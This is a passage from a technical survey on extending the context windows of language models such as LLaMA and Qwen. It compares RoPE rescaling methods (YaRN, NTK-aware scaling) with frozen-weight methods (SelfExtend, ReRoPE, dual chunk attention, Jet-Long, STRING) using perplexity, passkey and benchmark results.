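Peng and colleagues found the thresholds 1 and 32 by experiment on the Llama family and advise tuning them for other models. In LLaMA, with L = 2,048, YaRN leaves pairs 0 to 16 untouched, mixes pairs 17 to 40 and fully interpolates pairs 41 to 63. These are the factors by which the three methods slow selected pairs when s = 16:

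| Pair | Turns in training | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 33 | 16 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 24 | 10 | 16 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 41 | 0.89 | 16 | 6.1 | 16 |
| 63 | 0.04 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

YaRN changes the fast pairs less than NTK-aware scaling does. Unlike NTK-aware scaling, it also keeps the slow pairs within the range of angles they covered in training.

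The thresholds are based on the positional information each pair provides. A pair that never completes a turn within the training window has a different angle for every distance, so its angle relative to the first token identifies a token's absolute position. A pair with a short wavelength repeats its angles many times, so it only helps distinguish tokens that are close together, and slowing its rotation makes those tokens harder to tell apart. This is a hypothesis from geometry, which Peng and colleagues support with perplexity results without examining individual heads.

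The frequency changes alone make up a method called NTK-by-parts. YaRN adds one more step, which multiplies every rotated query and key by

0.1·ln(s) + 1.

For s = 16, this attention factor is 1.28. It multiplies both the query and the key, so attention scores are multiplied by its square, 1.63, and softmax concentrates more weight on the highest-scoring tokens. This adds no computation at run time, because software can build the factor into the table of sines and cosines that RoPE already uses.

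### What remapping restores and what training adds

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B with s = 16, which extends the window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. They tested each method with frozen weights and again after 400 training steps on 32,768-token pieces of books. If each step used 64 pieces, as in their main experiments, the training came to about 840 million tokens, less than 0.1% of LLaMA's pretraining. The table gives perplexity on the ten Proof-pile documents:

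| Method (s = 16) | Training steps | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 0 | above 100 | above 100 | above 100 | above 100 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 0 | 5.23 | 5.02 | 6.85 | above 10 |
| NTK-by-parts | 0 | 6.04 | 7.54 | above 10 | above 10 |
| YaRN | 0 | 4.61 | 4.24 | 3.66 | 3.45 |
| Position interpolation | 400 | 5.70 | 4.95 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
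| NTK-aware scaling | 400 | 4.39 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 400 | 4.14 | 3.75 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 400 | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

The original model scores 4.05 at 2,048 tokens. Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because Peng and colleagues cut the documents to the length being tested. The shorter tests therefore contain a larger share of opening tokens, which are hard for any model to predict because they have little context.

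At 32,768 tokens, YaRN has a perplexity of 3.45 with frozen weights and 2.77 after 400 steps of training, while position interpolation with frozen weights has a perplexity above 100. On a logarithmic scale, YaRN's better choice of frequencies and sharper attention close at least 94% of the gap between untrained position interpolation and trained YaRN. LLaMA's weights could therefore already model language at sixteen times their trained length far better than the results with position interpolation had suggested.

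Frozen YaRN is even slightly better at 32,768 tokens than position interpolation after 400 training steps, 3.45 against 3.57. So in Chen and colleagues' results, much of the training at large scale factors must have gone into undoing harm caused by the interpolation itself.

In this table, NTK-aware scaling is still better than position interpolation after training at 16,384 tokens and below. It is worse only at 32,768 tokens, far beyond the estimated reach of 12,400. EleutherAI summarizes the comparison more broadly, describing NTK-aware scaling as better without training and worse with it.

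The benefit of training depends on the scale factor. Peng and colleagues also extended Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens (s = 2). Training after YaRN lowered perplexity by 4% at 8,192 tokens, from 3.49 to 3.35. At 2,048 tokens, where the model needed no extension, training lowered perplexity by 3%, to below that of the original model. Most of the gain at s = 2 is therefore probably unrelated to length. At s = 16, training lowered perplexity by 9% at 2,048 tokens and by 20% at 32,768, so the model learned something specific to long texts, or at least to strongly rescaled positions.

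These perplexities can't show that the frozen model finds facts 30,000 tokens back. In a public discussion about adding YaRN to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, bloc97 said that untrained YaRN retrieves passkeys fairly well, but gave no figures (cebtenzzre, 2023, in *llama*).

The same discussion shows that a bug in the remapping code could be mistaken for a limit of LLaMA's weights. cebtenzzre's first version of YaRN gave LLaMA 7B, with no further training, a perplexity of 86 at 16,384 tokens. Jeffrey Quesnelle, one of the paper's authors, then found two errors in the code, one of which left out part of the scaling. At the same length and scale factor, bloc97's reference code gave a perplexity of 4.6. The two tests used different texts, and cebtenzzre's model was a compressed version, but neither is likely to explain much of a nearly twentyfold difference.

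The reference tests also used bases larger than the formula prescribes, for a fairer comparison with YaRN. On government reports at 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 6.43 with position interpolation, 4.83 with a base of 74,000 and 4.35 with YaRN. At 16,384 tokens, it was 45.1 with position interpolation, 7.70 with a base of 200,000 and 4.56 with YaRN. YaRN's advantage therefore doesn't come from a badly chosen base in the comparison.

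YaRN's division of the frequencies is probably not the best possible one. In Quesnelle's test of Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning at 16,384 tokens, YaRN alone gave 6.60, while a larger base combined with a mild form of YaRN gave 5.89. Part of that gap arose because YaRN alone ran with s = 8 when s = 4 would have been enough. Still, the 3.45 at 32,768 tokens is best treated as an upper limit, since a better division might lower it with the same frozen LLaMA weights.

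### What trained heads need from each frequency

The most informative comparison in the main table is at 2,048 tokens, where the text fits the trained length and all the damage comes from the remapping. Position interpolation and NTK-by-parts both slow the 23 slowest pairs by a factor of 16 and differ only in pairs 0 to 40. Yet perplexity is above 100 with position interpolation and 6.04 with NTK-by-parts, so the trained heads must depend heavily on the faster pairs turning at close to their original speeds.

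By contrast, the slow pairs can be changed a lot with little harm. When YaRN's attention sharpening is also applied, slowing them by a factor of 16 gives a perplexity of 4.61, not far from the original 4.05. The very slowest pairs can be slowed this much because they barely turn to begin with. Over a 2,048-token text, pair 63 turns by 14 degrees, whose cosine is still 0.97. Its contribution to the score depends mostly on the content of two tokens and hardly at all on the distance between them, so compressing 14 degrees to less than 1 changes little.

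This fits the finding by Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie that low frequencies supply most of the attention score in a trained model, because a pair can contribute a large amount without an exact angle. The slow pairs' angles do have to stay within the range seen in training, as shown by the failure of NTK-aware scaling at context lengths where it no longer keeps them there. Heads seem to need precise angles only from the fast pairs.

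Perplexity may exaggerate this contrast because it mostly reflects the use of nearby tokens, which fast pairs tell apart. Interpolation could badly impair a head that uses slow pairs to judge whether a token is 1,000 or 2,000 places back, yet have little effect on perplexity.

Preserving the fast pairs also helps on ordinary benchmarks, even after training. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA models with windows extended to 32,768 tokens on MMLU, a four-option exam where random guessing scores 25. The original model scores 35.7. After 400 training steps, the extended models score 25.9 with position interpolation, 27.7 with NTK-aware scaling, 32.7 with NTK-by-parts and 30.0 with YaRN. Position interpolation loses almost all of the original model's margin over chance, while NTK-by-parts and YaRN, which preserve the fast pairs, keep the most.

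The model extended with YaRN still loses about half of the original model's lead over chance. This loss is hard to reconcile with the YaRN paper's claim that the method has "no downsides" as a replacement for position interpolation, unless the claim means only that YaRN is no worse than position interpolation. The loss is smaller in Llama 2 7B, whose MMLU score fell from 43.8 to 42.5 when Peng and colleagues extended its context window sixteenfold.

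### Why attention needs sharpening

YaRN and NTK-by-parts apply the same rotations to queries and keys, and differ only in YaRN's attention factor. At 32,768 tokens, adding this factor lowers the model's perplexity from above 10 to 3.45 without fine-tuning. Restoring the angles to their training range is therefore not enough for good performance at this length.

An obvious possible reason for YaRN to multiply the attention scores is that longer texts have more tokens competing for attention. For a token with a 10-point lead to keep the same weight as the text grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, its lead must grow by ln(16), or 2.8 points, which means multiplying all the scores by 1.28. YaRN multiplies them by 1.63, which would be right for a token with a lead of only 4.4 points.

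But competition from extra tokens can't be the whole explanation. The attention factor already helps at 2,048 tokens, where it lowers perplexity from 6.04 to 4.61 even though no head has more tokens to choose from than in training. Peng and colleagues found further evidence of this, though they don't discuss it. They ran LLaMA 7B with s = 8 on 896 documents of about 16,000 tokens, tried different attention factors and split the results into 2,048-token segments. The best factor was mostly the same in every segment. Tokens in the first segment have fewer than 2,048 tokens before them, so they should need no sharpening if it only made up for extra competition.

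Some of the sharpening must therefore compensate for the interpolation. Slowing a pair brings the angles of different tokens closer together, which would make their scores more alike, and multiplying the scores spreads them out again. Nobody measured this directly in these experiments, but it explains why the effect appears at short lengths too. So YaRN's attention factor reflects more than how much harder attention becomes in a longer text.

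After 400 steps of training, the attention factor makes almost no difference to perplexity, which at 32,768 tokens is 2.77 with the factor and 2.81 without it. Training can sharpen attention on its own by enlarging the queries and keys.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, worked out how much sharpening a head needs as the number of tokens n grows. For each query, let N(g) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within g of the highest, counting the highest itself. They define

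Λ = max over g > 0 of ln N(g) / g,

and prove that Λ sets the scale for the factor that multiplies the scores. If the factor grows much more slowly than Λ, the top two tokens end up with nearly equal weights. If it grows much faster, one token takes all the weight. When every competitor trails the top token by the same gap G, Λ is ln(n)/G. In other cases, it depends on how closely the competitors crowd the top, so no single formula in n can suit every model.

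Their experiments agree with this. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its trained length of 8,192 tokens and multiplied the scores by ln(n) raised to various exponents, perplexity was lowest for exponents of 2 to 2.5. YaRN's factor contains a logarithm and acts on both queries and keys, so at very large lengths it behaves like ln(n) squared. But when Hayase and Karakida let a small GPT model learn its own sharpening from scratch, at lengths up to 1,024, the best fit was an exponent of 0.4 or 0.5. They also raised RoPE's base in the Qwen test, so some of the sharpening there may also have been repairing the effects of remapping.

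Other models need less sharpening than LLaMA. Peng and colleagues fitted their formula to the four LLaMA sizes and found that it also suited Llama 2, but EleutherAI reports that they replaced 0.1 with 0.07 for Mistral 7B. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with s = 4 did better on 512,000-token prompts when the researchers cancelled the attention factor and kept the rest of YaRN. Sharpening is clearly important for LLaMA without further training at s = 16, but the right amount differs between models.

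### Reasoning tasks with and without training

Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, tested YaRN on tasks that need more than finding one fact. One of them, MRCR, asks a model to pick out the right earlier turn from a long conversation with several similar ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which natively handles 32,000 tokens, scored as follows with frozen weights:

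| Conversation length (tokens) | Without YaRN | With YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 38.9 | 34.6 |
| 16,000–32,000 | 46.5 | 31.9 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 5.6 | 11.4 |

YaRN improves performance beyond the native length but reduces it below that length, so a user who applied it to every conversation would get worse results on the shorter ones. Dynamic scaling would avoid that loss. Even with YaRN, the score at the longest lengths is only about a third of the short-text score.

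On BABILong, where the model has to combine three facts scattered through a text, adding YaRN to the frozen model raised average accuracy beyond 8,000 tokens only from 20.7% to 21.2%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training is necessary, but the model scored only about 23% even on the short versions, so there was little ability for a remapping to restore.

They also fine-tuned the same model on BABILong with LoRA, using only texts of up to 8,000 tokens. With YaRN in both training and testing, the model scored 90.5% on short texts and 67.2% at 128,000 tokens. Without YaRN in either, it scored 63.0% at 128,000, so YaRN itself added little here. A third version scored 83.9% at 128,000. It gave the tokens of each short training text increasing positions, picked at random from a much longer range, and applied YaRN to those positions.

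None of these models was trained on long texts for this task. The random positions exposed the model to large distances, but it never had to search through more than 8,000 tokens. Its much better accuracy at 128,000 tokens suggests that many of the remaining errors with YaRN come from unfamiliar positions rather than an inability to reason over long texts. Because LoRA adjusted the model's behavior in every layer, this is evidence that the ability was easy to reach, as with Chen and colleagues' short training, not that the frozen weights already had it.

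### Use in released models

Changing the base and applying YaRN have both become standard practice. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods that developers of open models report. DeepSeek-V3 used YaRN to extend its context window from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, with 1,000 training steps at each stage. Hunyuan-A13B used NTK-aware scaling to reach 256,000 tokens. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 combined a larger base with YaRN.

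Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are the most relevant to the question of intact mechanisms. According to Mo and colleagues, training with a larger base took Qwen3 to 32,000 tokens and SmolLM3 to 64,000, and both reach 128,000 by applying YaRN only at inference. Qwen3 also uses a second method that splits the text into chunks. The developers of both models rely on frozen weights working at two to four times the length of the longest training texts. DeepSeek-V3's performance at 128,000 tokens is weaker evidence because its weights were trained on 60 billion tokens at that length. OLMo 3's performance is also weaker evidence because, as Mehta and colleagues note, the model already used YaRN's encodings in pretraining.

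Models from 2026 still use YaRN, with refinements. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that combine YaRN with position-dependent attention sharpening and support 256,000 tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose context window was extended from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Its developers applied YaRN only in the layers that attend to the whole text, and left RoPE unchanged in the layers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Gemma 3 had introduced this selective approach with position interpolation, and OLMo 3 had adopted it with YaRN.

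Three versions of Mellum 2 were trained on long texts and tested at 64,000 tokens on the retrieval benchmark RULER. The selective version scored 64, the version with a larger base in every layer scored 52, and the version with unchanged frequencies scored 33. The model's developers argue that the larger base needlessly disturbed the layers with short windows, which had been working correctly. That is plausible, but the first two versions also used different scaling methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which layers to rescale. The low score of the unchanged version resembles Chen and colleagues' result with the unscaled LLaMA.

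Mellum 2's scores were within about one point of their final level after 30 billion tokens of long-text training, and the next 87 billion added almost nothing. The router, which assigns each token to some of the model's specialized subnetworks, kept adapting to the longer sequences long after retrieval had stopped improving.

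## SelfExtend and STRING: reusing familiar distances with frozen weights

Chen and colleagues left open whether a pretrained model can retrieve anything from beyond its trained length L without further training. Position interpolation also gives attention heads fractional positions, which never occurred in pretraining. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 address both issues by keeping every weight frozen and using only whole-number distances that occurred in training. If a model then retrieves facts from far beyond L, the procedure for retrieving them must already be in its weights.

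### How SelfExtend assigns distances

Jin and colleagues introduced SelfExtend in *LLM Maybe LongLM*. If a key lies fewer than w tokens before the query, the pair keeps its true distance. For keys farther back, SelfExtend divides both positions by a group size G and rounds down, so that G consecutive tokens share one position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the far distance is

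⌊m/G⌋ − ⌊n/G⌋ + w − ⌊w/G⌋.

The last two terms make the grouped distances begin at about w, where the exact ones stop. With w = 1,024 and G = 8, a query at position 16,000 and a key at position 4,000 get a distance of 2,396 instead of 12,000. The other seven tokens in the key's group get the same distance.

SelfExtend computes attention scores with both exact and grouped positions. It keeps the exact-position scores for near token pairs and the grouped-position scores for far ones, then applies a single softmax to the combined scores. The softmax divides attention among near and far tokens together, as it did in training. Tokens in a group share only a position, so each keeps its own key and value.

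The largest distance stays below L as long as the text has at most

(L − w)·G + w

tokens. For Llama 2, with L = 4,096 and w = 1,024, that is 3,072 × 8 + 1,024 = 25,600 tokens when G = 8, and 50,176 when G = 16.

The useful reach may be shorter. Jin and colleagues used needle tests to derive a rule of thumb that the largest distance should stay below L/2, which lowers the two figures to 9,216 and 17,408. They suggest that models learn the longest distances poorly because these are rare in training.

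### Perplexity, passkeys and the sliding-window control

Jin and colleagues first tried grouping every token, without keeping any exact distances. The perplexity of Llama-2-7b-chat rose a little but stayed stable up to 8,192 tokens with a group size of G = 2, 16,384 with G = 4 and 32,768 with G = 8. Past each limit it rose sharply again, as it did at 10,000 tokens with G = 2. The weights were the same each time, and the limit moved in proportion to G, which is strong evidence that untrained distances cause the collapse.

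They then restored exact distances for the nearest 1,024 tokens and set G = 8. The table gives perplexity on the openings of 100 books, together with a control that cuts the attention into separate blocks of 4,096 tokens:

| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4,096 tokens | 6,144 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.18 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| SelfExtend | 8.89 | 8.83 | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.27 |
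| Separate blocks | 9.18 | 9.05 | 9.51 | 9.17 | 8.86 |

SelfExtend removes the collapse completely. But the control, in which each token can attend only within its own block, does slightly better at 16,384 tokens. The perplexity of 9 is therefore no evidence that the extended model uses distant text.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 provides a clearer comparison because it can run with a sliding window that limits each layer to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Its perplexity stayed between 9.2 and 9.5 up to 16,384 tokens with the window on, but was 55 at 10,240 tokens and above 1,000 from 12,288 with it off. SelfExtend kept perplexity between 8.9 and 9.4.

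Jin and colleagues then hid five-digit passkeys at many depths in texts of 4,000 to 24,000 tokens. Mistral retrieved every passkey with SelfExtend, but with the sliding window it retrieved only those inside the window. The two versions have the same weights and almost the same perplexity, so the difference in retrieval comes from whether attention can reach the passkey.

The passkey test provides the frozen-weight retrieval evidence that was missing for position interpolation. Mistral's window without sliding-window attention is 8,192 tokens, and the model found passkeys in texts about three times that long.

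The recovery also occurs without rotary encoding. MPT-7b-chat uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. At 8,192 tokens, four times the model's trained length, SelfExtend lowered perplexity from 196 to 11.6.

### Gains and losses on real documents

LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, gives a more mixed picture. Here the original Llama-2-7b-chat received at most 4,000 tokens of each document, while the version with SelfExtend received up to 16,000:

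| Task | Original | SelfExtend |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| MuSiQue (questions across documents) | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Qasper (questions about a paper) | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| RepoBench (code completion) | 43.8 | 54.3 |
| GovReport (summaries) | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| MultiFieldQA (questions about one document) | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| 2WikiMQA (questions across documents) | 32.8 | 30.2 |
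| Passage retrieval | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The large gains suggest that the frozen model can use the additional text. The small losses are harder to interpret, because LongBench's developers measured the original model's scores, while Jin and colleagues measured the others. Mistral's passage retrieval score didn't fall, but its code completion performance dropped by one or two points.

On L-Eval, a set of exam-style tasks, SelfExtend raised the average score from 33.1 to 36.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 39.0 to 42.1 for the 13-billion-parameter one. It also roughly matched further training. Vicuna-1.5-7B scored 37.0 with SelfExtend, and a version trained for a 16,000-token context scored 36.4.

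SelfExtend hardly changed Llama-2-7b-chat's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which went from 48.2 to 48.1 on MMLU and from 18.7 to 18.9 on a set of grade-school math problems. The first LLaMA, by contrast, lost about half its margin above chance on MMLU after it was extended with YaRN and then trained. SelfExtend avoids this kind of damage because it leaves nearby distances unchanged, and a user can switch it off whenever the text fits the original window.

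### How coarse the far distances can be

Jianlin Su, who led the work that introduced RoPE, proposed ReRoPE in *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings* (2023). ReRoPE gives every token outside the window the same distance, w, which makes it SelfExtend with a group large enough to hold all those tokens.

Su tested ReRoPE on Llama 2 13B with w = 1,024, measuring average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The unchanged model's loss was 1.50 at 4,000 tokens and 8.86 at 8,000. With ReRoPE, the loss was 1.50 at 4,000, 1.43 at 8,000 and 1.40 at 16,000. This decline is consistent with the model benefiting from more context, although longer samples also contain a smaller share of hard-to-predict opening tokens.

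Dang, Thoppay and colleagues (2025), in *SELF*, measured how coarser groups affect SelfExtend's perplexity, using Llama-2-7b-chat and one book. At 16,384 tokens, perplexity rose from 7.27 with G = 16 to 7.50 with G = 32 and 8.04 with G = 64. Their own method lets groups grow gradually with distance up to a maximum size, and at this length it gave nearly the same results as fixed groups of that size.

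Dual chunk attention keeps more detail. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided the text into chunks shorter than L, using 3,072-token chunks for Llama 2. Two tokens in the same chunk keep their true distance. When the key is in an earlier, non-adjacent chunk, the query is assigned the last trained position, 4,095, and the key is assigned its position within its own chunk. Keys at the same position in different distant chunks therefore get the same distance from the query. A separate rule for adjacent chunks keeps distances exact between nearby tokens on either side of a boundary.

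Without any training, this method gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 7.87 at 4,096 tokens and 7.89 at 32,768, where untrained position interpolation gave more than 100. At 65,536 tokens, the method's perplexity doubled to 15.9. The perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter model rose much less, from 5.24 at 4,096 tokens to 5.59 at 65,536.

An, Huang and colleagues also added the three rules one at a time. When tokens could attend only within their own chunk, perplexity was low but the model missed passkeys in other chunks. Allowing attention across chunks improved retrieval but raised perplexity sharply, because neighbors separated by a boundary lost their true distance. Adding the rule for adjacent chunks brought perplexity back down and preserved the retrieval gains. The model evidently needs exact distances to predict text fluently, but it can find a passkey at a quite inaccurate distance if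 that distance is familiar.

On four tasks with long documents, dual chunk attention raised the average score of Llama 2 70B from 29.5 to 37.8. Llama 2 Long, a version trained on a further 400 billion tokens, scored 40.7. Dual chunk attention therefore achieved about three quarters of that improvement with the weights frozen.

### Jet-Long on newer models

*Jet-Long*, from NVIDIA, applies the same approach to recent models. It sets the group size to n/L, rounded up, where n is the current length of the text and L is the trained length. A text that fits within the trained length is therefore processed exactly as before, and a longer one gets the smallest group size that works. In the main experiments, the nearest 2,048 tokens keep their exact distances.

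The table shows scores for models with frozen weights on RULER, the retrieval benchmark. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are versions trained to follow instructions, and Llama 3 8B is a base model.

| Model | L | Score at L | Test length | Unchanged | YaRN | SelfExtend | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8,000 | 91.5 | 32,000 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,000 | 91.5 | 128,000 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
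| Qwen3-8B | 32,000 | 77.6 | 128,000 | 3.0 | 56.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256,000 | 74.7 | 1 million | 26.8 | 57.7 | – | 64.0 |

At four times the trained length, the two Qwen3 models keep more than 85% of their score at L. Llama 3 keeps 80% at four times the length and less than half at sixteen times. Most of the retrieval ability therefore carries over to moderately longer texts, but "intact" would be an exaggeration for Llama 3 at 128,000 tokens. RULER's longer texts also contain more irrelevant material, so some of the loss may be unrelated to positions. *Jet-Long* cautions that familiar distances don't guarantee familiar hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers.

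Grouping beats YaRN by a large margin in all these comparisons, but it doesn't beat every rescaling method. On Qwen3-8B at 64,000 tokens, dynamic NTK-aware scaling scored 77.6, ahead of Jet-Long's 74.9.

The same researchers removed the window of exact distances from the base version of Qwen3-8B. When the nearest 256 tokens kept their exact distances, the model scored 83.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens. When none did, it scored 4.9, even though the group size at that length is only 2. Jin and colleagues had seen only a small rise in perplexity when they grouped all distances in Llama 2. The models differ, but the results suggest that perplexity can badly understate this kind of damage too.

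### Order among far tokens

Grouping discards information that some tasks may need. Two far tokens in the same group get the same rotation, so the position signal can't show which came first. In Jet-Long, even a near and a far token can share a distance. With G = 4, a token 2,100 places back gets a distance of about 525, the same as the token 525 places back.

A model can pass a passkey test without precise distances between the query and the far text, because it only has to recognize the number, but a head that fetches the token exactly 5,000 places back would need them. SelfExtend can't show whether such a head exists, because it removes the precise distances that head would use. Its success shows only that frozen weights can find far tokens by their content.

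The order of far tokens isn't completely lost, though. Earlier layers process each token together with its neighbors at exact distances, so its vector can carry information about what came just before it. *FOLD* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation, relies on coarse position information that hidden states already contain.

An experiment by Su suggests that a model can use such information to copy text in order. A model with 100 million parameters and a trained length of 512 tokens predicted next tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens. With ReRoPE and a window of 64 tokens, it was right 69% of the time on repeated text and 45% on ordinary text. The difference implies that it was copying from earlier repeats. Those repeats very likely lay outside the window, where ReRoPE gives every token the same distance.

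Jin and colleagues found something similar with passkeys of up to 100 digits. Llama 2 with SelfExtend continued to do well on long passkeys, while most of the models with further training failed beyond 64 digits. But the texts were only 16,000 characters long, or around 4,000 tokens of English, so the result is weak evidence about order at much longer distances.

The best direct comparison is again in *Jet-Long*, which replaced grouping with YaRN-style frequency interpolation for the far tokens of Qwen3-1.7B. Interpolation gives every token its own position, but grouping scored higher on average, by 7.0 points at 64,000 tokens and 4.3 at 128,000. This suggests that keeping to angles seen in training helps more than having precise positions on most of these tasks. At 128,000 tokens, however, interpolation scored higher on four of the 13 tasks, including two that require finding a fact among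 many similar ones. *Jet-Long* gives the loss of token order within groups as a possible reason but did not test it.

### Rare distances inside the trained window

SelfExtend lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7b-chat at 4,096 tokens from 9.18 to 8.89, even though the text already fit in the model's context window. Dang and colleagues also measured a drop, from 7.23 to 7.10 with G = 16. At this length, SelfExtend with G = 8 never uses a distance above 1,407, so one explanation is that the longer distances were hurting the model's predictions. The effect is small, and Su's loss measurements on a base model show no such gain.

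An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, argue that long distances do harm because models see them too rarely. In a training sequence of L tokens, the distance i occurs

f(i) = L − i

times. With L = 2,048, neighboring tokens supply 2,047 examples of distance 1, while only the first and last tokens are 2,047 apart. The share of pairs at a distance of at least a·L is about (1 − a)². Distances in the upper half of the range therefore make up 25% of pairs, and those in the top quarter about 6%.

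Real training data is more skewed because many documents are shorter than L. An, Zhang and colleagues found that in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, the upper half of the distance range accounts for less than 20% of pairs and the top quarter for less than 5%. Most of the skew would remain even if every document filled the window.

To see whether this matters, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of 2,000 tokens and one on 4,000. They hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded each model's limit, the longest text in which it could still find at least two. The 4,000-token model reached a limit of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But by the time either model's limit reached 1,280 tokens, its training had included about 100 billion examples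 of the distance 1,280. The number of examples of a distance therefore predicted success better than the length of the training sequences did. This is only suggestive, because they tested just two models.

Su's small model gives independent support. Its accuracy on repeated text was 78% with a ReRoPE window of 256 tokens and 71% with a window of 384, but only 7% with a window of 512. A distance of 512 is just one more than the longest in training, so the angles are almost the same as those used in training. The 512 window differs from the other two because training included hardly any examples of distances that long.

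### How STRING shifts positions

STRING, short for "shifted rotary position embedding", replaces rare distances with common ones inside the trained window. It leaves distances below a threshold S alone and changes every longer distance i to

i − S + W,

where W is a small number that keeps the far tokens from seeming closer than the query's immediate neighbors. An, Zhang and colleagues set S to a third of L and W to 128.

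In Llama 3.1, which has a 128,000-token window, STRING changes distances beyond about 43,700. The token just past this threshold gets a distance of 128, while the token right after it in the text keeps its true distance of about 43,700. The farthest token gets about 87,500. STRING reuses distances that were common in training, but it scrambles the order of near and far text much more than SelfExtend does.

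The scores still improved, in some cases enormously. All of these results are at about 128,000 tokens with frozen weights:

| Model and test | Original | STRING |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, four hidden numbers | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B, RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, key-value lookup | 2.2 | 76.1 |

In key-value lookup, a model must find the value that belongs to a given key in a long list. With 128,000 tokens, the original 70-billion-parameter model almost always fails, but the same weights succeed three times in four when the distances are changed. A failure inside the advertised window can therefore also come from unfamiliar distances, since a distance that was rare in training may be nearly as unfamiliar as one that never occurred.

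The gains on other tasks are smaller. An, Zhang and colleagues report results on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a long-text benchmark, including key-value lookup. STRING raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average on these tasks from 45.3 to 56.9. Without key-value lookup, the average rose from 50.6 to 54.5. The score for answering questions about long English texts rose from 13.7 to 16.7, so better retrieval didn't bring a comparable improvement in reading.

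The rarity of long distances may not explain all of STRING's success. An, Zhang and colleagues also ran SelfExtend, ReRoPE and dual chunk attention as if the trained length were two thirds its real value, so these methods avoided the rarest third of distances too. Llama 3.1 8B found 65.8% of the hidden numbers with SelfExtend, 53.6% with ReRoPE and 72.8% with dual chunk attention, compared with 66.0% when unchanged and 95.2% with STRING.

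Unlike SelfExtend and ReRoPE, STRING keeps consecutive far tokens one position apart, so a head can still distinguish their order. Dual chunk attention also does this within each chunk, but it places all distant chunks at the same range of distances. Part of STRING's advantage may therefore come from preserving local order in the far text. Grouping STRING's far tokens would test this, because it would remove their exact spacing while still avoiding the rare distances.

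## Llama 2 at 128,000 tokens: how much further training is needed and what it teaches

Methods that keep every weight frozen lose accuracy as the scale factor grows, so developers who want a context window of 128,000 tokens usually rescale RoPE and then train the model on long texts. Researchers disagree about what this training does. Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* that Llama 2 had mostly learned to use information anywhere in a long text during pretraining, even though its pretraining sequences were only 4,096 tokens long. They hold that 1 to 5 billion tokens of further training "unlock" this ability. They attribute the opposing view, that training must "inject" a new ability, to Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who trained Llama 2 on another 400 billion tokens in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*.

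### What the 400 billion tokens were for

Xiong and colleagues don't fit this description well. They report that models adapt to longer sequences "within a few thousand steps". At 4 million tokens per step, that is roughly 10 billion tokens, much closer to Fu's budget than to 400 billion. They also conclude that having many long texts in the training data is not the key to good performance.

The long training run also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on short math problems from 35.2 to 41.3, and the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 45.3 to 47.8. Xiong and colleagues credit the extra computation and new data for these gains, so the amount of training they did is a poor guide to how much they thought a longer window required.

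One of their experiments even supports Fu's position. They pretrained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. One used 32,768-token sequences throughout, while another used 4,096-token sequences for the first 80% of training and then switched to the longer ones. The second model needed 40% less computation and did about as well on two of four long-text tasks. It was slightly worse on a third and clearly worse on questions about scientific papers, where it scored 25.0 against 28.6. Short sequences can evidently teach most of what the first model learned from long ones, although the last fifth of pretraining is still a lot.

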